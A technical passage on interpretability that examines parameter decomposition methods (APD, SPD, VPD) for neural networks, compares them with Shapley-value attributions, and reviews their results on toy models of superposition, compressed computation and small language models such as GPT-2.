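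Some components of the five-feature toy model of superposition meet the full condition. When only the first feature is present, with value 1, the components $Z^{(2)}$ to $Z^{(5)}$ never change the output, whichever other components are present. They read features that are absent, so without $Z^{(1)}$ nothing reaches the hidden layer and every output is 0. With $Z^{(1)}$, each of the four adds at most 0.309 to its own output, and the bias of −0.31 keeps that output at 0.

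They are still not dummies of the whole network, because a dummy in the axiom's sense must be null on every possible input, and the network needs $Z^{(2)}$ when the second feature appears alone. Under Shapley's linearity axiom, a component's score for the whole network is the average of its scores on single inputs. If each feature appears alone on a fifth of the inputs, a component contributes 0.69 to the total output on its own inputs and nothing on the rest, so its Shapley value in the averaged game is 0.69/5, or about 0.14.

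### Shapley values for neurons

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the same axioms to the components inside a network almost five years before APD. Their players are the filters of an image classifier, and the value of a set of filters is the network's performance, such as its accuracy, with only those filters working. To remove a filter, they fix its output at its average over a validation set, without retraining the network. They state the null-player condition for neurons, giving as an example a neuron whose parameters are all zero. Combining this condition with symmetry, additivity and the requirement that the values sum to the full network's performance gives Shapley's formula.

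An exact calculation would have to cover every subset of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, the larger of the two networks Ghorbani and Zou studied. They instead sampled random orders in which to remove the filters. They skipped the stages at which the network had lost too many filters to work at all, and used most of their samples on filters that might or might not belong in the top 100.

Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. This is good evidence that the ranking finds important filters, but little evidence about dummies, since 20 filters are only about 0.1% of the network. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their method with conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues' complete attribution for hidden neurons. When they removed filters in order of conductance, they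 had to remove about twice as many to reduce the network to guessing.

Neuron Shapley and minimality measure different things because Neuron Shapley averages over images. A filter with a value of 0.5 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the others gets 0.0005 overall, which is hard to distinguish from a dummy's score. A decomposition that is minimal on each input would still include the filter for that one image. Similarly, when Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on a single class, such as zebras or dumbbells, they found filters whose removal ruined the network's recognition of that class but left its overall accuracy intact.

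A filter's Shapley value can also be negative. In a network that classifies faces by gender, removing the filters that most lowered accuracy on a balanced set of faces raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. Parameter decomposition would count such filters as needed, because it tries to reproduce the network's outputs, including its mistakes. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also treats neurons as players and uses their Shapley values to find the neurons most responsible for changes in a network's predictions.

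### A component in a flat region

A single weight is enough to show that a score can satisfy the dummy axiom and still miss a component that matters. Take the output

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-wx),\qquad w=2,\quad x=1,$$

which is the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against plain gradients, with a weight added. The ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is 1. A small change in $w$ has no effect, and the gradient score of $w$ is 0. But if we remove $w$, the ReLU receives 1 and the output falls to 0. As the only player in its game, $w$ has a Shapley value of 1.

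The gradient score still satisfies the axiom. If an output never depends on a weight, its gradient with respect to that weight is zero, so every dummy scores zero, as the axiom requires. But the axiom allows other units to score zero too. Even a rule that gave zero to every unit in every network would satisfy the axiom, though that rule would fail completeness.

The possible masks form a cube, with the full network at the corner where every mask is 1. The gradient depends only on the output right next to that corner. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns the whole face of the cube where the needed components have masks of 1, and the dummy axiom concerns the entire cube. In the example, the output with a mask $m$ on $w$ is the smaller of $2m$ and 1, so it stays at 1 until we have removed half of the weight. The smallest correct importance is therefore ½, which means we can remove half of $w$,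 not that $w$ supplies half of the output.

VPD no longer chooses components by gradient, but Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to draw graphs of how subcomponents influence one another. They warn that a saturated softmax makes these graphs systematically underestimate the effect of removing a subcomponent. For example, suppose an attention layer gives two positions the scores 10 and 0, one subcomponent supplies the entire 10, and the layer's output equals its attention weight on the first position, which is 0.99995. The gradient-based estimate of how much the weight would fall without the subcomponent is about 0.00045. Removing the subcomponent would actually make both scores 0 and lower the weight to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large as the estimate.

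### Components that cancel

Now suppose that on some input one component adds 3 to the output, another adds −3, and the rest of the network supplies 5.

| Which of the two we keep | Output | Minus the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 0 |
| Only the one that adds 3 | 8 | −9 |
| Only the one that adds −3 | 2 | −9 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |

In the earlier one-weight network, we can remove the components 3 and −3 together but not separately, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as needed in the VPD paper. Applying the dummy axiom gives a similar result. Each component shifts the output by 3 whether or not the other is present, so neither is a null player, and their Shapley values are 3 and −3.

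The Shapley values change if the game measures performance instead of the output. Ghorbani and Zou illustrate the interactions that Shapley's formula takes into account with two neurons that help a network only when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. The pair in the last column of the table behaves this way. Whichever component is added first contributes −9 and whichever is added second contributes 9, so each has a Shapley value of 0. The formula considers every combination, but averaging them gives both components the same value as a dummy, so a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a component is a null player.

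Removal tests avoid this because errors in different combinations cannot cancel each other out. If both components had an importance of 0, independent random masks would cause a mean squared error of 1.5, and the worst masks would cause an error of 9. Training can remove these errors only by raising both importances towards 1 or by changing the components.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the strict rule because it lets them combine explanations of different inputs. If the set $S_1$ reproduces the output on one input and $S_2$ on another, their union should reproduce both outputs. Suppose the cancelling pair counted as unneeded on the first input under a looser rule, and the second input needs only the member that adds 3. The union would then contain that member without its partner, and the output on the first input would be 8 instead of 5. Under the strict rule, $S_1$ already contains both members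 of the pair, so adding further components does not change the output. Combining explanations only adds components to a set that is already sufficient, so it does not require the classical condition that an unneeded component also make no difference when needed components are missing.

A different decomposition can remove the cancellation. Suppose a network's only matrix is the row $(3\;\,{-3})$, and its inputs are multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). If each entry is a separate component, the two components output 3 and −3 on (1, 1), and 3 and 3 on (1, −1), so the network needs both components on both inputs. If the whole row is one component, it outputs 0 on (1, 1) and 6 on (1, −1), so the network needs it only on (1, −1). If the two kinds of input are equally common, the network needs an average of two components per input under the first decomposition and half a component under the second.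 Because the strict rule counts cancelling components as needed, minimality favours decompositions in which fewer components cancel.

### Components that can replace each other

Returning to the saturated weight $w=2$, we can split it into two components, A and B, with a weight of 1 each. On the input 1, the output is

$$F(m_A,m_B)=\min(1,\;m_A+m_B).$$

Either component alone keeps the output at 1. In either order, the first component added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Neither is a null player, since each raises the output when the other is absent, and symmetry requires equal scores because the two are interchangeable.

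The importances are correct if they sum to at least 1, as with the earlier pair of subcomponents that could replace each other. Minimality selects the split with the lowest importance penalty, $g_A^{\,p}+g_B^{\,p}$.

| Exponent $p$ | Penalty for (1, 0) | Penalty for (½, ½) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | One component |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Equal shares |

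With exponent $p$, splitting importance equally between two identical components gives a penalty of $2^{1-p}$, so the importances respect symmetry when $p > 1$. When $p < 1$, minimality requires one of the two components to count as needed and the other as unneeded. When $p = 1$, every split that sums to 1 has the same penalty.

VPD's exponent falls below 1 after 250,000 of the 400,000 training steps. In this example, equal shares give the lowest penalty of any split before that point and the highest after it. Any small difference between the two importances then tends to grow, so which component ends up as the needed one may depend on noise in training. The conflict with symmetry arises only when components can replace each other. If the network needed both A and B to produce any output, their importances would both be 1 under every exponent.

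It is debatable whether this is a defect. Either component alone is enough for a short description of how the network can produce its output. But a description that omits B leaves out information needed to divide credit between the components or to predict what would happen without A.

VPD's frequency penalty could make two interchangeable components look like two specialists. Suppose A and B can replace each other at 1,000 positions in a batch. If A is rated as needed at all of them, the frequency penalty is $\log_2 1001\approx9.97$ per position. If A is rated as needed at 500 and B at the other 500, the frequency penalty is $\log_2 501\approx8.97$ per position, and the importance penalty is the same either way. The formula therefore favors dividing the positions between A and B, but only an experiment could show whether training finds such solutions.

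When A and B read and write the same directions in the same matrix, training can merge them, which removes the choice. The merged component is the original weight of 2, and its importance of ½ gives a penalty below 1 under any exponent. The problem is more likely to persist when components are in different layers or read different directions.

### Backups in real networks

Language models contain parts that can replace each other. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, that took over when the heads normally responsible for a job were removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, which the SPD paper cites for self-repair, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. Both studies removed heads or layers, so they show that backups exist but not how many of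 a decomposition's unneeded subcomponents are backups.

Ghorbani and Zou found related evidence in image classifiers. They retrained one network with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, here half at a time. The retrained network could lose almost half of its filters, lowest value first, with little harm, but removing the 30 most valuable ones ruined its performance. Ghorbani and Zou also report that Shapley values identified the filters critical to a class better than removing one filter at a time did. Backups would produce that result, because removing either of two interchangeable parts alone has no effect, while each has a Shapley value of ½. Other interactions between filters could also produce it.

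The heads in GPT-2 small behave differently from A and B in the last example, because they do much of their work only after others have gone. To model this, let B supply whatever is missing from A's contribution:

$$F(m_A,m_B)=m_A+m_B\,(1-m_A).$$

In the intact network, A supplies the entire output and B supplies nothing. The sets of whole components have the same values as before, so the Shapley values are again ½ each. But equal importances of ½ are no longer correct, because the output falls to 0.75 when both masks are ½. The output stays at 1 under every permitted mask only if at least one importance is 1. Of the choices that meet this condition, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the smallest minimality penalty for any exponent, so symmetry fails.

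The two solutions are also equally minimal, so optimizing for minimality could select B as the needed component and treat A as unneeded, even though A alone produces the output in the intact network. Removal tests would not reveal this, because B takes over as A is removed. The components identified as needed can therefore produce the output, but they are not always the ones that normally do.

This matters to anyone who wants to remove an ability from a model. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine erasing some of a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that are important in biology texts and not elsewhere. If the decomposition is mechanistically faithful, the edited model should behave as before on every input where those subcomponents aren't needed. But they are needed on biology texts, and mechanistic faithfulness doesn't constrain what the remaining subcomponents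 do there without them. If one of the remaining subcomponents is a backup, the knowledge may survive, so we would have to test the edited model on biology.

### Weights that the data never uses

In the last case, a weight makes no difference on any training input but would matter on others. Suppose the network is the single row $(2\;\,5)$ and every input in the training data is (1, 0). The output is always 2. The weight of 5 is always multiplied by zero, so it fully satisfies the dummy condition on this data. Any attribution that obeys the axiom can give it zero and ignore it, but a decomposition can't ignore it because its components must sum to the original weights, including the 5.

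Neither faithfulness nor minimality determines where. The table gives three decompositions that sum to the row and need one component on every training input.

| Components | Needed on (1, 0) | Needed on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 5) | The first | The second |
| (2, 5) and (0, 0) | The first | The first |
| (2, −7) and (0, 12) | The first | Both |

The three decompositions describe the same network differently on the input (0, 1), which was not in the training data. In the first, the network handles the new input with separate machinery. In the second, it reuses the component it already had. In the third, two large contributions of −7 and 12 partly cancel. On the training data, all three components that read the first input are removable or needed in the same way, so removal tests cannot distinguish between the decompositions either.

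Simplicity only partly determines where the 5 goes. All the non-zero components have rank one, so rank doesn't distinguish between them. APD's penalty also depends on a component's size, but it applies only to the components that an input uses. The penalty is 2 for the component (2, 0) and about 5.4 for (2, 5), so it would push the 5 out of the active component but wouldn't determine which inactive component the 5 goes into. SPD has no such penalty. In VPD, the 5 could in principle stay in the remainder, which would be removable on every training input, but the heavy penalty on the remainder's size pushes the 5 into the subcomponents.

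Which subcomponent receives it can then depend on details unrelated to the network's behaviour. Suppose two subcomponents have fixed output factors $u$ of 1 and ½, and neither yet contains any of the 5. The faithfulness penalty changes the second entry of each $v$ in proportion to $u$, and the subcomponent's weight is $u$ times that entry. Gradient descent therefore splits the 5 in the ratio of the squares of the output factors, 1 to ¼, putting 4 in the first subcomponent and 1 in the second, although neither number has been tested on any input.

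The importances are just as uncertain on new inputs. In the decomposition into (2, 0) and (0, 5), training on this data does not reward a predictor for giving the second component an importance above 0. If the predictor still gives it 0 on the input (0, 1), the components it marks as needed output 0 where the network outputs 5. If (2, 5) is a single component and the predictor marks it as needed, the output is correct. That doesn't make the single component a better account of the network, since the 5 might serve a purpose unrelated to the 2.

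More varied training data would settle the question in this example, because adding (0, 1) would let the tests reach the 5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest narrowing the data instead, decomposing a model on only a chosen subset to save computation. They expect this to recover just the subcomponents relevant to that subset. The tests would then miss any weight that is used only on the excluded data, as they miss the 5, so the decomposition's treatment of that weight would not show how the model handles other text.

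## Tests on small networks whose parts are known

Several different decompositions can satisfy the criteria on the training data, so a low training loss doesn't show that a method has found the right parts. The developers of APD and SPD therefore tested both methods on small networks whose parts they believed they knew in advance. APD and SPD decomposed one of these networks differently, and the developers had to reconsider what the right parts were.

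### Recovering the columns of a matrix

The simplest test uses both versions of the toy model of superposition, one with five features in two dimensions and the other with 40 features in ten. The expected parts are the columns of the matrix $W$, one per feature.

Braun and colleagues score a decomposition with two numbers. For each column of $W$, they find the component whose corresponding column is closest to it in direction and record the cosine of the angle between them. They also divide the length of the component's column by the length of the original. A perfect decomposition averages 1 on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same scores for SPD.

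| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A cosine of 0.996 corresponds to an angle of about five degrees, so both methods found the right directions. But APD's columns were about 11% too short in the smaller network and 6% too short in the larger one, while SPD's were almost exactly the right length. In the smaller network, five of SPD's 20 subcomponents learned one column each and the other 15 shrank to nearly zero. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this result held across different random starting points and that SPD needed less tuning than APD.

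Braun and colleagues observed that APD's components still summed to $W$, so the weight missing from each column must have been in other components. For example, suppose that each of five components holds 0.9 of its own column and 0.025 of each of the other four. Every column then adds up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.025 = 1. The faithfulness penalty is zero and the cosine similarity is 1, but the length ratio is only 0.9.

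APD's simplicity penalty can give this mixed arrangement a lower total loss than the correct one. In the earlier idealised network, the five columns have length 1 and point to the corners of a pentagon, and the biases are −0.31. A component's singular values add up to 1 if it holds only its own column, but to about 0.94 in the mixed arrangement. When the first feature appears alone with value 1, the mixed arrangement lowers the first output from 0.69 to 0.50, which adds about 0.007 to the mean squared error. Braun and colleagues gave the simplicity penalty a weight of 0.7 in the five-feature network, so the smaller singular values reduce the loss by 0.042, which is more than the error adds.

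Braun and colleagues also suspect interference between features, which adds noise to the target network's output. A component may take on small amounts of other columns to reproduce that noise. SPD's importance penalty does not depend on a subcomponent's size, so it does not directly shrink subcomponents during training.

The two scores compare columns one at a time and ignore the rest of each component, so leaving $W$ whole as a single component would score 1 on both. APD's scores therefore mean little without Braun and colleagues' plots, which show that each component closely resembles a single column. SPD's cosine similarity is more informative because its subcomponents are rank-one matrices, whose columns are all parallel. The pentagon's five columns point in different directions, so matching all of them requires five subcomponents.

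### An identity matrix in the middle

To test whether SPD would split a simple linear map into needlessly many pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix $I$ into the toy model:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,Wx+b).$$

An identity matrix in $d$ dimensions has rank $d$, so it needs at least $d$ rank-one pieces. The expected total was therefore 5 + 2 = 7 subcomponents for the smaller network and 40 + 10 = 50 for the larger one.

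SPD found both totals. Of the 20 subcomponents available for the 2-by-2 identity, it used two, and the rest had negligible size. It also recovered the columns of $W$ with a cosine similarity of 1.000 in both networks. The length ratios were 0.992 and 1.031, so the columns in the larger network were about 3% too long. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed to find the right parts of this model but give no scores for it.

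SPD therefore avoided the split in the earlier pentagon example, which divides the identity into one piece per feature and which minimality disfavours. But the experiment covers only a single linear map, and it doesn't show what happens as the number of available subcomponents grows, which is when feature splitting appears in sparse dictionary learning.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

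Braun and colleagues designed a harder test, which they call the toy model of compressed computation. The network receives 100 features, each present 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1, and it should output

$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for every feature. A fixed random matrix assigns each feature a direction in a list of 1,000 numbers, the residual stream. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads this list through the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its results back through the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. The transpose of the first matrix then reads off the outputs. The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the 50 neurons have to supply 100 ReLU functions.

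The network could assign one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the rest. The trained network instead used several neurons for each function and treated all the features about equally, which gave a lower error. When feature 42 was 1, for example, the corresponding output was about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues expected APD to find 100 components, one for each function.

Braun and colleagues started with 130 components because some "die" during training, meaning that no training input activates them any more. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. To compare these with the target network, they calculated each neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying how strongly the feature affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the corresponding output. The components used the same neurons as the target network, but the neurons' contributions were somewhat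 smaller than in the target network.

Braun and colleagues then used an ablation test to check whether the other components were unneeded. They removed half of the components at random and ran the network again. In one set of runs they always kept the components responsible for the features in the input, and in the other they always removed them. The error stayed fairly low when they kept these components and rose sharply when they removed them. This is good evidence that most components had specialised, although they only tested removing components entirely and did not search for the most harmful combinations.

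In both sets of runs, the errors had two peaks. Braun and colleagues attribute this to components that had learned part of a second function. Suppose that the component for feature 7 also supplies part of the function for feature 42. When only feature 42 is present and a random half of the components is kept, the feature 7 component is included in about half of the runs. The error is lower in those runs, whether or not the main component for feature 42 is also kept. Removing the feature 7 component changes the output even though it appears unneeded, so the decomposition does not meet the strict definition of an inactive component.

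### Choosing how many components to keep

Some of these imperfections came from the number of components that APD kept per input, $k$. Braun and colleagues considered $k=1$ a natural choice because an input contains one feature on average. But about 37% of inputs contain no feature and about 26% contain at least two. Batch selection allows for this variation between inputs, but the total number of features also varies between batches. A batch of 2,048 inputs contains 2,048 features on average, with a standard deviation of about 45.

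With $k=1$, nearly half of all batches therefore contain more features than the number of components APD keeps. APD can lower its error in these batches by putting two functions into one component. With $k=1.28$, the value Braun and colleagues chose for their main results, APD keeps 2,621 components per batch, which is almost always more than the number of features. The surplus lets training spread one function over several components.

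When Braun and colleagues trained with $k=1.28$ and then allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable minority of features. Training with $k=1$ left fewer such features, but more components computed two complete functions.

These errors affect minimality in opposite ways, and both make the number of active components a poor estimate of how many functions the network is using. Merging functions into one component makes the count too low, while spreading a function across several makes it too high.

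In a two-layer version of the network, Braun and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by restricting each component to rank one in every matrix. A rank-one matrix responds to only one input direction, so it cannot fully compute two functions that depend on different features. With this restriction, APD spread hardly any functions over several components, even at $k=1.28$.

### Two answers for the output matrix

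APD and SPD both split $W_{\text{in}}$ into one part per feature, but they split $W_{\text{out}}$ differently. APD split it into about 100 components, each roughly corresponding to one feature. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which were important at once even when the input contained a single feature. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that all 50 belong to one rank-50 component, which is the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$. They judged APD's result incorrect and attributed it to a poor choice of $k$.

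They also say they were originally unsure whether the network had a separate mechanism for writing each function's result to the residual stream or used $W_{\text{out}}$ as a single linear map for all of them. Nobody had established the right parts of this matrix before the test, so the disagreement does not simply mean that one method matched a known answer and the other missed it.

One argument for SPD comes from the rank of $W_{\text{out}}$, which is 50. Suppose that 100 rank-one pieces sum to $W_{\text{out}}$, and that each piece alone reproduces the matrix's complete output for one feature. By the same trace argument used earlier for the identity matrix, the number of such pieces must equal the rank, so 100 pieces cannot do this exactly.

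We can divide $W_{\text{out}}$ so that each piece affects only one of the network's 100 outputs. These pieces sum exactly to $W_{\text{out}}$, and each gives the correct value at its own output. However, features share neurons, so the neurons' response to feature 42 also affects the other 99 outputs, and the piece for output 42 omits those effects.

Small leaks can add up to a large error. The neurons contribute about 0.6 to output 42 when that feature has a value of 1, which is 0.36 when squared. If they also changed each of the other 99 outputs by 0.05, the squared changes would total about 0.25. So whether $W_{\text{out}}$ has 100 useful parts or only one depends partly on whether the decomposition must reproduce the leakage. Both methods compare their outputs with the target network's, including the leakage, which favours SPD's result.

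SPD's decomposition also depends on how heavily it penalises importance. Bushnaq and colleagues tried several coefficients for this penalty. When the coefficient was too low, a single feature made many subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ important. At an intermediate value, SPD found the decomposition they consider correct, with 100 subcomponents for $W_{\text{in}}$ and 50 for $W_{\text{out}}$. When the coefficient was too high, SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into roughly one subcomponent per feature, much as APD had, probably because omitting the leakage then adds less to the loss than keeping 50 subcomponents important.

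The high coefficient also pushed the importance of the main subcomponents far below 1 and caused large output errors, which is a good reason to prefer the intermediate setting. Bushnaq and colleagues give other reasons that are harder to assess. They say their result better fits a theory of computation in superposition, but the theory was still unpublished. They also report that SPD matches the neurons' contributions more closely than APD, but their calculation combines each subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ with the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$, whereas Braun and colleagues used each component's own part of both matrices. The closer match therefore can't show whether $W_{\text{out}}$ should remain whole.

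Researchers would need another way to choose the coefficient in a network whose parts they don't know. Across the toy models, Bushnaq and colleagues used values from 0.003 down to 0.000005, although the penalty's exponent also varied. They suggest checking that the decomposed network performs almost as well as the original, that its output errors are no larger than interference could explain, and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. They also suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and seeing whether SPD recovers it as a single component.

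### What the network had learned

Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues investigated how the target network did better than one neuron per function in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The expected 100 parts came from the training task, but a network doesn't have to solve a task the way its designers imagine.

The explanation begins with the random directions in the residual stream. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but their dot product is typically about 0.03 in size instead of zero. When the residual stream carries $x_i$ to its output, it therefore adds a little of every other feature. If $W_E$ is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the neurons would have to supply

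$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E,$$

to make every output correct. The first term is the intended task. The second cancels the unintended mixing of features, and Bhagat and colleagues call $M$ the mixing matrix.

Each entry of $M$ is small, but one feature affects 99 other outputs. If the feature is 1, the squares of the resulting errors add up to about 0.1. The neurons can therefore lower the total error by correcting the mixing, without getting any better at computing ReLU functions.

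Bhagat and colleagues separated the two terms and changed the size of the mixing matrix. The network's advantage grew with the mixing and vanished when they removed it. The neurons' learned directions also lay mostly in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with the 50 largest eigenvalues. Weights constructed from $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern of the trained network's errors but not its performance. Bhagat and colleagues concluded that the network is not a suitable model of computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

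Braun and colleagues had suspected that the network might be doing something other than computation in superposition, because its solution seemed to depend less than expected on how rarely features appeared. They could not settle the question, so they chose the name "compressed computation" to avoid confusion. The later result casts doubt on whether the network has a separate mechanism for each of the 100 functions in its task.

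It also affects the disagreement over $W_{\text{out}}$. Some of what the neurons write to the other 99 outputs may be a learned correction for the mixing rather than accidental leakage. If so, a decomposition that discards it would omit part of what the network learned to do. This further supports keeping $W_{\text{out}}$ whole, although Bhagat and colleagues studied the target network, not its decompositions.

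The agreement about $W_{\text{in}}$ is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the way the network receives its inputs already makes such a split possible. Let $e_i$ be the direction for feature $i$. The 100 directions are linearly independent, so for each feature there is a vector $v_i$ with $v_i\cdot e_i=1$ and $v_i\cdot e_j=0$ for every other feature $j$. For every possible input, the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ then acts exactly like

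$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}(W_{\text{in}}e_i)\,v_i^\top.$$

Each term in this sum has rank one and outputs zero unless its feature is present. We can adjust the vectors $v_i$ in directions orthogonal to every input so that the terms sum exactly to the full matrix.

This construction works even if $W_{\text{in}}$ contains random numbers, so a split with one piece per feature exists whatever the network has learned. Finding that split is evidence that SPD's training works, but it doesn't show that the network learned 100 separate computations. The one-layer experiment also gave SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it could not have found more.

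The parts are therefore "known" in different senses in these experiments. In the toy model of superposition, we can inspect the columns of $W$ and check that the network needs only one of them when a single feature is present. In the compressed computation model, the developers inferred the parts from the training task, so if SPD doesn't find them, the inference could be wrong rather than the method.

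The study by Bhagat and colleagues is also only partly independent, since Stefan Heimersheim worked on both that study and the APD paper. The developers have released the code for both methods, but independent researchers do not appear to have published replications of these toy decompositions.

### Functions spread over several layers

Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons into two successive layers of 25 and trained the network on the same 100 functions. This tests whether a method can recognise a computation that uses neurons in more than one layer.

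Starting with 200 components, APD found parts that used the appropriate neurons in both layers. The ablation test gave results similar to those for the one-layer version, but APD made more mistakes, and more of its components represented two functions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings.

SPD started with 400 subcomponents for each matrix in the two-layer network. It split both input matrices into 100 subcomponents, one for each feature. This is a better test of whether SPD finds the right number than the one-layer experiment, because SPD started with many more subcomponents than it needed. The subcomponents of the two output matrices were all important together, so Bushnaq and colleagues treated them as one rank-50 component spanning both layers.

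A third network had 102 features and 51 neurons, 17 in each of three layers. SPD started with 500 subcomponents per matrix and found 102 parts spread over the three input matrices, along with one rank-51 component for the output matrices. These counts are consistent with the one-layer result, but as in that case, it is uncertain what the network computes.

The researchers themselves grouped the input matrices' subcomponents by matching those that responded to the same known feature. These experiments show that SPD can find the pieces of a computation in several layers, but not that it can group them when nobody knows the features in advance.

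In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were systematically a little larger than those of the target network. This did not happen with one or three layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that poor settings may be responsible. They also found that, although SPD was easier to use than APD, its results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random starting point.

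### A network built by hand

For another test, Braun and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they knew its parts. The network receives a number between 0 and 5 and four control bits. Each bit switches on a different function made from a sine and a cosine, and the output is approximately the sum of the functions that are on. Ten neurons, usually spread over two layers, approximate each function, and no neuron is used for more than one function. The correct decomposition therefore has four components, each containing the weights for one function.

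When Braun and colleagues ran the network with only APD's selected components, it reproduced the four functions almost perfectly. Most of the weights in each component belonged to a single function, but some components had non-zero weights where the target network had none. Two components also lacked weights that should have carried their neurons' results from one layer to the output. Those weights appeared to be in other components instead.

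Braun and colleagues describe this as a cherry-picked example from many runs. Small changes to the settings produced very different results. They suggest that hand-written weights may be harder for APD to decompose than trained ones, or that the simplicity penalty may discourage a component from having only a few weights in a layer. The example shows that APD can come close to the correct parts, but not how often it does.

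It also shows why matching the output is not enough. The four functions looked almost perfect even though some weights were in the wrong components, and Braun and colleagues could identify those errors only because they had written the network. Bushnaq and colleagues report no SPD result for this network, so we don't know whether SPD would place those weights correctly.

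## How much of a language model the needed components reproduce

Because a language model's true parts are unknown, researchers can test a decomposition by keeping only the components rated as needed, running the model on ordinary text and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

### SPD on small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts SPD to transformers. SPD's original predictors of causal importance look at one position in the text at a time, so in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" they would have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more to the output. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to the predictors to let them use the surrounding text.

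The first model tested was a transformer with two attention layers and one head in each. It reads a sequence in which a special token appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and must output the token that followed the first appearance. In the first layer, the token after the special one receives the information that the special token came before it. In the second layer, the final position finds that token and copies its identity.

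SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each query, key and value matrix. It used only one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, the second layer's value matrix, where about five were active at a time. Christensen and Smith suggest that this matrix needs more because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to output. The subcomponents were active at the positions that the two-step solution predicts, and the needed ones reproduced the output almost exactly. The first layer's attention pattern matched the original much less closely than the second layer's. This is probably harmless because training counted only the prediction at the final position, and most of the first layer's attention doesn't affect that prediction.

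Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. In the model's first MLP (multilayer perceptron, the layer of neurons that follows each attention layer), two subcomponents were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these three subcomponents' directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

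With so little data, the criteria leave almost all of the weights untested, like the weight of 5 in the earlier one-row network. Christensen and Smith observed that this allowed training to build a new shortcut in the last layer that wrote the right answer directly, so that nearly all the components in the earlier layers were rated as unneeded. The result was more minimal than an accurate decomposition but did not describe GPT-2. To discourage such shortcuts, they added losses that replace only a random subset of layers at a time, so that no shortcut can rely on the other layers being replaced too. VPD's random selections of matrices work similarly.

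Christensen and Smith compare their count with the whole model and replace varying sets of layers, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe this work as a decomposition of a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues are right in their other criticism, that nobody tested these decompositions with masks chosen to do harm. We also can't tell from the two sentences how well a few subcomponents would reproduce GPT-2's behaviour on ordinary text.

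### A four-layer model

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own language model on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has four layers, each with six attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. VPD decomposed all 24 matrices in these layers but left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of the model's 67 million weights.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At each token position, an average of 205 had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those in use. Of these 205, 92 were in the last layer and only 19 in the second.

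An average of 205 subcomponents over 24 matrices is between eight and nine per matrix. So according to VPD, matrices with an average rank below nine can replace, at any one position, matrices whose rank can be as high as 768. Storing 205 subcomponents takes between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. But different positions need different subcomponents, so explaining a whole text would involve many more than 205.

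To see how much this saving worsens the model's predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy, the usual training loss of language models. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. They removed the remainder components and tried several masks on the subcomponents.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
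|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
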